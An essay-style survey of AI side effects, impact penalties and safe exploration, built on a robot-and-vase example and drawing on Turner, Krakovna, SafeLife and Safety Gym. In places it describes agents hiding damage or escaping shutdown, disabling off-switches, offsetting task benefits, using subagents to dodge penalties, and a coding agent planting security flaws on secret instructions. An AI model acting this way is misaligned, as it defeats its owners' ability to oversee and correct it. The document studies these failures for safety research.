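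Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the agent could ask, but would need a standard by which to answer. While deciding, it would still be judging by its present goal. By that standard, a robot that started to care about vases would earn 4 points a trip instead of 6, so it should stay as it is. Häggström thinks that if an agent did abandon paperclips for something worthier, this would show that its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips.

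He allows that an agent may change its goal under threat. In his example, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it complies. The maximiser agrees because doing so serves its original goal.

Häggström's reply works well for an agent with one definite goal. It is less convincing for an agent with several vague goals, as people seem to have, and he leaves open whether people have final goals at all. Such an agent might change a lot on reflection, but that alone does not show that it would change in the direction its owner hoped for.

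*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to separating intelligence from values in the first place. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. This is a reason to doubt that an evolved creature would care only about paperclips, but its values need not include its owner's vase. (Cats are intelligent and thoroughly evolved, and vases are not safe around them.)

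*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* raises a different objection, that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible and then treat it as evidence that hostile AI is likely. That inference would be a mistake, but Turner's argument doesn't depend on it. He needs only the weaker claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), that being very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that a trained AI will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

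Language models provide a more practical objection. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws on work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini to argue that these models understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to study how robots should behave, goes further and presents its data as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, arguing that common sense comes naturally as systems approach general intelligence.

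Turner's argument already grants that a capable agent will understand what people mind. These findings would count against it only if understanding what people mind also made an agent want to avoid it. But developers train language models on human writing and then train them further to be helpful and avoid harm, so understanding and good behaviour may appear together because developers trained for both.

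*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues, I think largely correctly, that alien motives are mainly a worry in agents that optimise extremely hard for long-term outcomes, and that developers don't have to build such agents. Avoiding them could make a paperclip-maximiser catastrophe much less likely, but it would do little to protect the vase, since a robot only has to plan four steps ahead to break it.

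### Reasons to be careful anyway

An agent may also avoid side effects because they would interfere with its own objective. If the broken pieces added three steps to the short route, that route would return 3 points, and the robot would take the detour without caring about the vase. Turner allowed for this in the same exchange, where he wrote that a competent agent would act on its understanding only if it were aligned, whether for "instrumental or terminal reasons" (terminal means for its own sake).

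The most general reason of this kind is to avoid being corrected. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would mostly have reason to stay in operation and keep their goals unchanged, since both make them more likely to achieve those goals. An agent that expects people to switch it off or retrain it for breaking things therefore has a reason not to break them.

How far this protects the vase depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the robot makes one trip a day, past a new vase each time, and its owner will switch it off for good if they catch it breaking one. Let d be the chance of getting caught each time and n the number of trips still to come. Breaking today's vase gains 2 points and puts the later trips at risk. If the robot would break the vase on all those trips too, they are worth

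6 + 6(1 − d) + … + 6(1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹ = 6(1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) / d

The expected loss is d times this, or 6(1 − (1 − d)ⁿ). That is less than the 2-point gain when

(1 − d)ⁿ > 2/3

If d is 10%, the robot avoids the vase until its last four trips and then goes through it on each of them until it is caught. If d is 1%, it does so on its last 41 trips. Even if its owner always catches it, it breaks the vase on the last trip, because it has no future reward to lose.

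So the protection fails when the robot can hide the damage, has little future reward at stake, or would gain more from a single act of damage than it would lose. It also fails if people cannot switch the robot off. Several of these conditions could become more common as agents become more competent. For example, a clever robot could hide a broken vase by sweeping up the pieces and ordering an identical one. More generally, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that agents with misaligned goals may have incentives to deceive people about them.

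Instrumental reasons can also make side effects worse. The paperclip maximiser converts the Earth into paperclips because the Earth is useful material, not out of carelessness.

### What each view holds fixed

Turner's account is compatible with the view that a competent agent would avoid side effects, because he is describing an agent that maximises the written reward, not one that wants to do what its owner wants. If a robot of each kind were confident that its owner didn't care about a vase, both would value the short route at 6 points and take it, even though it destroys the vase. If they then learned that losing the vase is 10 points worse for the owner, the reward maximiser would still value the short route at 6 and keep taking it, while the other robot would value it at −4 and take the detour.

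The two robots gained the same knowledge, but they had different objectives. Turner makes an agent more competent while keeping its objective fixed, whatever that objective is. Those who see side effects as failures of knowledge assume that the agent wants to do what people want, and keep that fixed. Both views can be right, because they are about different agents.

The choice of agent often reflects what a researcher is working on. The Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* describes Shah's research as aiming at systems that pursue the objectives their users intend, instead of those literally specified. If that research succeeds, the side effects that remain will mostly be mistakes. Turner is asking what would happen if someone built a very capable agent without solving that problem. (John Wentworth argued in the same comment thread that the core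 of the alignment problem is the same at every level of capability.)

### Unsafe for whom?

Turner's argument about exploration relies on the assumption that what is unsafe for people is also bad by the agent's own objective. This is true in many familiar cases. The robot on DeepMind's island loses its chance of a reward when it walks into the water, and a helicopter that crashes can't finish its flight. A competent agent would want to avoid both outcomes even if it didn't care about people's interests.

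But suppose the robot whose reward ignores the vase tries driving through it to find out whether that is quicker. The experiment is safe by the robot's own objective, and it might save two steps on every later trip. Learning that its owner considers the experiment unsafe would not give the robot a reason to stop, and neither would learning that its owner considers the broken vase a side effect. In this case, the exploration problem is an alignment problem for the same reason that side effects are.

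If the reward includes a large enough penalty for damaging the vase, the robot has a reason to look for a safer experiment. It can then avoid the damage only if a safer experiment exists and it knows enough to look for one before it hits the vase.

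## Penalties on the agent's impact

Since no designer can list every harm in advance, some researchers have looked for one general penalty to replace the list. They take reward away from the agent for changing the world, without trying to say which changes people would mind:

total reward = task reward − λ × impact

Impact measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as its state if the agent had done nothing. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of impact. If λ is 0, the agent ignores its impact. As λ rises, the agent gives up more task reward to keep its impact down, until doing nothing is its best option.

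Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who led two of the main proposals, described this work on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP as "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated and hard to specify, but a rule like "keep your impact low" might be easier. An agent that followed it might not do what people want, but it should at least not turn the Earth into paperclips.

The approach suits the kind of agent Turner described, because it changes the agent's objective and leaves its competence alone.

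### Counting the states still within reach

A simple way to measure impact is to check whether the agent can still get back to where it started. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this doesn't work well, because every irreversible act receives the same penalty. An agent that breaks a hundred vases is penalized no more than one that breaks a single vase. In DeepMind's box environment, even the careful route leaves the agent on the far side of the box, unable to get back to the exact starting position. The agent receives the full penalty whichever way it pushes the box, so it takes the shorter route and leaves the box in the corner.

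Their alternative is relative reachability, which compares how easily the agent can reach every possible state now with how easily it could from the baseline. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, "max" means that the agent takes the best possible route, and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the chance of ever getting there. With x as the present state and b as the baseline state, the impact is

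impact = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0)

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over every state y. The agent pays for states that have become harder to reach, and gets nothing back for states that have become easier to reach.

In the vase example, let γ be 1. Slightly less than half of the states have a whole vase, because the robot can't stand on the vase's square while the vase is there. The robot can reach every state from the starting state, but once it has broken the vase, it can never again reach a state with a whole one, so the impact is about ½. If the penalty is applied once, the short route returns about 6 − λ/2 and the long route still returns 4. The penalty therefore protects the vase only if λ is above about 4.

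How often the robot is penalized also matters. Suppose it hits the vase on its second step and is penalized on that step and each of the two remaining steps. The short route now returns 6 − 3λ/2, and any λ above 4/3 is enough to make the robot avoid that route.

Now suppose there is no long route, and the robot can get a reward of 0 by staying where it is. If the penalty applies only once, the robot will go through the vase as long as λ is below 12. So with λ between 4 and 12, the robot breaks a vase only when there is no way around it. Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty to a strict ban on irreversible acts because they wanted this flexibility. Under such a ban, a robot could never make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs.

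But that range isn't right for every owner. If losing the vase is 10 points worse for an owner, even the only route to the door isn't worth taking, and λ should be 20. The same λ would then apply to every other change the robot makes.

A λ that is high enough for a weak planner may also be too low for a stronger one. With λ at 5, breaking the vase incurs a penalty of 2.5 points, and the robot takes the detour. If it then discovers a two-step route through the vase, that route scores 10 − 2 − 2.5 = 5.5 points, which is more than the detour's 4.

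Relative reachability distinguishes only slightly between one broken vase and a hundred. With γ at 1, breaking one vase puts half the states out of reach, breaking two puts three quarters out of reach, and breaking all hundred nearly all of them. The first broken vase adds λ/2 to the penalty, and the tenth adds about λ/1000. A robot that has had to break a few vases therefore has little reason to spare the rest, and making it more competent doesn't change that. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting some states more than others, possibly with weights learned from people.

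### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner's own method, attainable utility preservation, measures impact by goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, note that a broken machine in a factory hinders almost any goal one might have there, including the one the designer intended but failed to write down. If an agent preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals, it will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, and the designer can correct the reward later.

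The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which the agent never actually pursues. For each auxiliary reward i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get on it by taking action a in state s and then doing its best on that reward from there on. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. The agent's new reward is

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the task reward and

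penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Dividing by the scale stops the penalty from growing just because somebody wrote the auxiliary rewards in larger numbers.

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards. The robot could score 10 on one by putting the vase on a shelf, and 8 on the other by parking at the window. Breaking the vase reduces the first attainable score to 0 and leaves the second at 8. The penalty is 10 and the scale is 18, so the robot loses 10λ/18, or about 0.56λ. It will take the detour if λ is above 3.6. If neither auxiliary reward had involved the vase, breaking it would have incurred no penalty.

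Turner and colleagues generated the rewards at random instead of choosing them. In their version of the box environment, five random rewards were enough to stop the agent from pushing the box into the corner. They took this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve others. But in such a small world, a random reward assigns a number to every state, so the box's position affects almost all of the rewards. In a larger world, a few random rewards could easily miss something the agent's owner cares about.

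Unlike relative reachability in its original form, this penalty also applies when the agent becomes *better* able to achieve the auxiliary goals, because people need to be able to correct the agent. Suppose the agent expects people to switch it off unless it hides. Hiding preserves its ability to do many things, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from hiding. Failing to penalize gains is more serious with a more capable agent, which would be better at hiding. But Krakovna and colleagues noted that a penalty on gains can also hinder changes people want.

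### What to compare the world with

Both measures need a baseline, and each obvious choice gives the agent a reason to do something its designer didn't intend.

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. But the world changes even when the agent does nothing, and this baseline penalizes the agent for those changes too. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the problem with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish is moving towards a hungry customer who will eat it when it arrives. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt on its way to an unrelated goal. They call this interference. Greater competence makes it worse, because a more capable robot could prevent many more of the changes that people make.

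The inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the world with how it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the robot isn't penalized for it. But suppose the robot's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. The robot takes the vase off and collects its reward. In the comparison world the vase falls and breaks, so the rescue counts as an impact. Under most versions of the penalty, the robot can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

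This behaviour, called offsetting, undoes the benefit of the task. For example, an agent that cured a fatal disease would have a reason to make sure the patients died anyway. Offsetting, too, gets worse as agents become more capable, because they can undo more.

Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each of the agent's actions with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, the vase would stay safe if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to put it back. This baseline can miss delayed harm. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it is about to hit the ground, it will break even if the robot does nothing.

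To catch such cases, the agent can simulate the future after each action, assuming that it then does nothing, and compare this with the future after inaction. A more competent agent does this better because its world model predicts more delayed effects. But in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe a case that better prediction doesn't fix. A robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot foresees this and receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing the door doesn't remove the earlier penalty either, so the robot has no incentive to close it.

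Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to comparing the world with one where the agent had done nothing from the start. In that world the door is closed and the vase is whole, so the robot has a reason to close the door. But closing the door undoes an effect of the robot's own actions, and the same incentive makes the other robot put the rescued vase back on the belt. People want the robot to close the door but not to put the vase back, and the baseline doesn't distinguish between the two.

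Doing nothing can be a poor baseline. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so an agent judged against that outcome would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A baseline of following the road would be better, but Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that it is hard to define one that works for every task. A more competent driver would have the same problem, because the designer chose the wrong baseline.

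### Preparing for the next task

The 2020 proposal by Krakovna and colleagues that goes with the door example starts from the idea that one reason side effects matter is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, a robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The proposal gives the agent extra reward for still being able to carry out possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state of the world. A task that would take the agent n steps from its present state has value γⁿ, and the extra reward is the average value over all the tasks, multiplied by a number that sets how much future tasks matter.

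On its own, this extra reward would make the agent take the customer's sushi, because the sushi might be useful for some future task. So they add an imaginary second agent, which has done nothing until now and then starts on the same future task. If the second agent would need n′ steps to complete the task, the value becomes γ raised to the larger of n and n′. In the second agent's world, the customer has eaten the sushi, so that agent could never complete a task that needs it. The real agent therefore gets no credit for being able to complete such a task, and has no reason to take the sushi.

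They also defined interference exactly. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy does better than the baseline policy when the only reward is the extra one for avoiding side effects. They proved that their method gives no such incentive in a deterministic world, meaning one without chance events. The method can still lead to offsetting, since in such a world it produces the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

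### Results in gridworlds

The experiments on these methods are several years old and used very small worlds. Turner and colleagues compared their 2019 method in five such worlds with an agent that had no penalty, relative reachability, and versions of their own method with one feature changed. Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

| Agent | Keeps box out of corner | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off-switch alone | Leaves rescued vase off belt | Lets pallet reach person |
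|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Same, starting-state baseline | succeeds | succeeds | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Same, inaction baseline | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
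| Same, penalty only for losses | succeeds | succeeds | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Same, learned without a world model | succeeds | succeeds | fails | succeeds | succeeds |

Most of the failures in the last three columns are to be expected from the arguments about baselines. They show that the baseline and what is penalised matter more than whether the agent counts states or goals. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their stepwise baseline and penalised gains too.

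The agent without a world model failed the off-switch test for a different reason. It compared disabling the switch with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on and a discount factor of 0.996, that comparison gives a penalty of 1. Comparing disabling the switch with being switched off would have given a penalty of 250. The agent didn't look far enough ahead, so better planning would help.

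Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments separated the same design choices and found similar patterns. However, they chose λ separately for each penalty in each environment by trying eight values and keeping the one that did best on the hidden performance score, which someone putting a robot in a real house wouldn't have. In 2020 they used a more practical rule, choosing the strongest setting that still let the agent complete its task.

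With exact calculations, the 2020 method produced no side effects or interference in the four environments where it could run. The fifth contained three boxes and three coins, and there the exact method ran out of memory. A neural network that approximated the calculation could handle it, but still caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no penalty. Better learning would presumably reduce that number. (None of the five environments had a rescued vase to put back.)

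### SafeLife

It wasn't clear that such methods would work outside tiny grids. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a harder set of environments and wrote that impact measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent can move around and create or destroy cells, and a small disturbance can spread chaotically. SafeLife has billions of possible states, too many to calculate the reachability of each.

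Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got around this by using only one auxiliary reward. Their agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to increase this reward, and usually another 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

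The tasks rewarded the agent for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and the reward did not depend on the green cells also on the grid. Turner and colleagues measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. The results below compare the agent with one trained without the penalty, using the same standard algorithm, PPO.

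| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% as many | higher |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% as many | lower |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% as many | about the same |

It is surprising that a single, nearly meaningless auxiliary reward did this well, and that the penalty sometimes came with more task reward. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty also happened to guide the agent's learning. But they tested the agents in the same environments used for training. In two of the three tasks without random cells, a crude penalty for any change from the starting state prevented more side effects than their penalty did, but also reduced reward more. When cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty wandered and usually earned no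 reward.

The results also depended heavily on the method's settings. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made it stop moving. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards didn't help, although more had helped in the small gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. They did find that more complex auxiliary rewards were harder to learn, which should become less of a problem as learning algorithms improve.

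### A penalty for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted Turner's penalty for agents built on language models. Nobody can calculate Q-values for everything such an agent might do, so they use scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

U(a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

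Here U(a) is how much the agent favours action a, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and the baseline a₀ is a cautious default action.

They also deal with the problem of choosing λ, by adjusting it as the agent works:

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η scales the adjustment. With α at 10% and η at 0.1, λ goes up by 0.09 after a harmful action and down by 0.01 after a harmless one, so it stays level when one action in ten does harm. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm can't exceed α, however the situations arise. Their proof assumes that the default action is always harmless and that the overseers always score other actions differently from it.

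The experiments used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical acts such as stealing and betrayal. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In ten runs of one game, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% without a penalty. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the agent earned about as much reward as before. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, slightly above the target, and the reward dropped from 54 to 39.5, close to the 35 that the agent earned by always taking the safest option. Weaker overseers also limited how often a coding agent succeeded in following secret instructions to plant security flaws.

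This use of impact penalties is practical but no longer minimalistic, because the designer has put a good deal of information about values back in. Each overseer judges a particular ethical matter, such as harm or honesty, and the default action is the one with the fewest violations.

The method also needs someone to notice harm when it happens. An agent that could hide its violations would look harmless, and λ would keep falling. Overman and Bayati add that controlling an average rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, where the first failure may be the one that matters.

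### Can anyone define impact without values?

Wei Dai's doubt about reversibility applies to impact in general. He asked how an agent could tell what is "high-impact" before it has a utility function, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is.

Undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of λ/2 for breaking the vase because this permanently changes one yes-or-no fact about the room. A permanent scratch on the floor or the death of the owner's cat would also change one such fact and get the same penalty. The designer can increase the penalty for the cat's death by giving the cat's states more weight, or remove the penalty for the scratch by leaving it out of the description of the room, but needs to know what the owner values to do either.

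Filan put a similar problem to Krakovna on AXRP. A butterfly flapping its wings may change all the weather on Earth a year later, and this shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately steering a hurricane into a city should. Krakovna agreed with a point she credited to Rohin Shah, that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She also mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special to somebody.

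She replied that an impact measure doesn't have to be free of values. Preferences can enter through how the agent represents the world, or through the weights on different states. But then it might be just as easy to learn people's preferences directly, as the methods for inferring them from a written reward or a tidy room try to do. Krakovna was uncertain about this, but thought a separate term for low impact might help people understand what the agent was being rewarded for.

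Turner's work suggests another reply, that one can often protect what people value without knowing what it is, because so many goals depend on the same things. I find this fairly convincing for factory equipment and clean floors, but less so for things that matter to one person for one reason. If the robot broke an heirloom vase and replaced it with an identical one, it would restore every option that its description of the room includes, but the owner would still be upset. Making the robot more capable wouldn't help the owner, because it would only make the robot better at calculating its penalty and finding replacements.

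### Helpers, large tasks and unpredictable worlds

Armstrong has also pointed out that an agent may act through a subagent, a second system that it builds or puts to work. Turner's penalty depends on what the first agent could achieve. Suppose the robot builds a helper that earns the task reward by any means, while keeping the robot's own abilities as they would have been if the robot had done nothing. The helper can make large changes to the house while the robot incurs little penalty. A designer could try to measure everyone's options as well as the robot's, but would then have to decide whose options to count and how much weight to give them. Only a fairly capable agent could build such a helper, so this failure becomes more likely as agents improve.

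Some tasks also need a large impact. An example from Schimpf and Fluri's *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* (2022) is an aligned AI protecting people from unaligned ones. The paper analyzes relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and future tasks, and none of these three methods distinguishes good large impacts from bad ones. Schimpf and Fluri acknowledge that this matters only if people want an AI to do such a job.

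One answer, which Krakovna's omelette example suggests, is that a large enough task reward will outweigh the penalty. But with relative reachability, once the agent has put most states out of reach for good reasons, further damage adds almost nothing to the penalty, as with the tenth vase. People are likely to give more ambitious tasks to more capable agents, so this problem would become more common as agents become more capable.

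Schimpf and Fluri raised two more problems, by argument rather than experiment. One is that the methods assume the agent can observe the whole state of the world, while real agents see only part of it, and small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system such as the weather. This affects the future-task method most, because the agent has to simulate a world without its own actions from the beginning. More capable agents would predict better, but physical limits on measurement would remain. Schimpf and Fluri noted that even an AI with a complete set of human values could cause catastrophic side effects because of these limits. That supports the view that some side effects come from missing knowledge, whatever the agent's objective.

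The other problem is that an agent has to learn its reachabilities or Q-values before the penalty works. It can learn them in a training environment, which may differ from the real world, or in the real world, where it can do damage while it learns. Turner and colleagues likewise said that their SafeLife agents could make serious mistakes during training. An agent that started with more knowledge would need less of this learning.

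In the 2018 gridworld experiments, the agent began by assuming that it couldn't get from any state to any other, and revised this assumption only from moves it had made. A robot that learned this way would have no reason to expect that breaking a vase closes off options until it had moved around a room with an intact vase. It would also need to have broken a vase to know what state results. Krakovna and colleagues therefore treat safe exploration as a separate problem about learning, for which penalties on side effects are at best an incomplete solution.

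## Learning without dangerous trials

A penalty for breaking vases won't protect the first vase if the robot hasn't yet learned that vases break. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the fundamental problem with trial and error. Without prior knowledge or a model of the world, a reinforcement learner learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. This is dangerous when the world contains traps, which are states from which the agent, or the people it affects, cannot recover.

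Traps quickly become a problem under epsilon-greedy exploration, in which an agent takes a random action with probability ε at each step. Suppose a robot can move in four directions, and one of them always leads off a ledge. Even if the action it rates best is always safe, it has an ε/4 chance of falling at each step. Knowing about the ledge doesn't help, because the random choice ignores everything the robot has learned. With ε at 0.1, only about 8% of such robots last 100 steps.

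Designers often lower ε as the agent learns. If ε is 1/t at step t, the robot never stops exploring, so it eventually falls. After a million steps, about one robot in 40 is still on the ledge. If ε is 1/t², about 64% of the robots never fall, but each robot takes an average of only 1.6 random actions in its life, so it barely explores.

### Putting a price on harm

Most research on safe exploration keeps the harm separate from the task. The usual frame is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It adds one or more cost functions to the ordinary decision process, and the agent looks for the policy that maximises

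E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

while keeping

E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every cost i

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward at step t, discounted by γ and averaged over chance events. Each cost function cᵢ scores one kind of harm, for example 1 if the agent breaks a vase and 0 otherwise. The limit dᵢ is the most of that harm the designer will accept on average. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the field's prevalent formalism.

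OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains constrained reinforcement learning with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine at the start, and if trips pay well enough, the car may earn the most by driving recklessly. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

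The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as the price of one unit of cost. The agent trains on the reward r − λc, and the algorithm then compares the resulting average cost J with the limit d and changes the price:

new λ = λ + η(J − d), but never below 0

This is much the same rule that Overman and Bayati use for their language-model agents, and η again sets the size of each change.

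In the vase example, the short route returns 6 and breaks the vase, while the detour returns 4. Suppose the owner puts out a new vase for every trip and will accept one broken vase in ten trips, so d is 0.1. Suppose also that η is 0.5 and that the robot chooses its best route under the current penalty.

1. On the first trip, the price is 0, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase. The price rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45.
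2. On each of the next four trips, the short route is still worth more than 4, and the robot breaks another vase. The price reaches 2.25.
3. On the sixth trip, the short route is worth only 3.75, so the robot takes the detour. The price falls by 0.05.
4. The price keeps falling until it drops below 2. The robot then breaks another vase, and the price jumps up again.

In the long run, the robot breaks a vase on exactly one trip in ten. Its average return is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2, the best possible under this limit.

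An adjustable penalty λ can also adapt as a robot becomes more capable. If the robot discovers a two-step route through the vase, worth 8 points, it will start breaking vases again under the old penalty. The penalty then rises to about 4, and the robot goes back to breaking one vase in ten. A designer who had fixed λ by hand would have had to notice the change and choose a new value.

But the robot broke five vases before it took its first detour, and it would break about as many with a limit of zero. The constraint describes an acceptable policy but doesn't provide a safe way to learn it. A limit on the average is also unsuitable for harms that should never happen, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. Kushwaha and colleagues discuss stricter constraints that must hold at every step, such as a maximum torque for a robot arm that could ruin its hardware by exceeding it once. They note that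 learning under such limits is hard and that engineers often enforce them with a separate safety filter.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI built Safety Gym to measure how well agents learn under constraints. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. The obstacles include dangerous areas of floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty make 18 environments, and the layout changes at the start of every episode so that a robot can't memorise a route.

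The robot incurs a cost of 1 on every step in which it does something unsafe, and the tests set a limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues recorded the final policy's reward and cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. This average includes accidents during learning, which the final scores on DeepMind's island did not include. It also measures a kind of regret, meaning how much worse the learner did than an agent that knew what to do from the start. The measure is imperfect because a robot whose cost swings widely can score the same as a steady one.

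The tests compared two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, trained without a penalty for unsafe behavior, with versions of each that used an adjustable penalty. They also included Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update. The averages below cover all 18 environments, with PPO's result set to 1.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over training |
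|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with adjustable price | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with adjustable price | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The adjustable penalty nearly eliminated accidents above the limit, but also most of the reward. CPO was surprisingly bad at meeting the limit, contradicting an earlier paper by Achiam and others. The results depended heavily on the robots' skill. With TRPO and an adjustable penalty, Point earned 57% of the reward it earned with plain PPO, but Doggo earned only 5%. Doggo could learn to walk without penalties for accidents, and it could stay within the limit, but it struggled to do both.

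These results are from 2019 and used three runs per environment with hand-tuned settings, so better algorithms may well do better. But even a robot that exactly met the limit throughout 10 million steps of training would have done something unsafe on 250,000 of them. One of Safety Gym's developers later joked that current methods need to hit a wall millions of times before they learn to avoid it.

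Ray and colleagues think this is a basic limitation of standard learners that don't store past experience or build a model of the world, because such learners have to keep having accidents to learn about them. An agent that remembered its accidents, or could predict new ones, would need fewer. To avoid even the first accident, an agent needs some knowledge before it starts learning.

### Keeping a way home

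Someone can give the agent that knowledge by specifying a region where mistakes are harmless. Amodei and colleagues describe a quadcopter that can experiment freely while it is high enough for a person or another program to rescue it if something goes wrong.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) let the agent work out such a region as it goes, by visiting only states from which it expects to be able to return. They point out that people already do this, as when a skier avoids a slope into a valley that has no lift. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed that an agent could get from any state to any other, and so could eventually recover from any mistake.

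In their method, the user chooses a home state and a safety level δ. An exploration policy is safe enough if the agent has a return policy for which

P(agent gets home after a recall) ≥ δ

The recall can come at any time, and the probability accounts for what the agent doesn't know about the world. It isn't enough for a way home to exist, because an agent that knows one of two paths leads home but can't tell which may choose the wrong one.

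One of their examples is a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The robot can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. In one position, if the robot stepped east, it could return only through a square it hasn't seen, and one of that square's five possible heights would block the way. The step is therefore safe with probability 0.8, and a robot with δ set to 1 won't take it.

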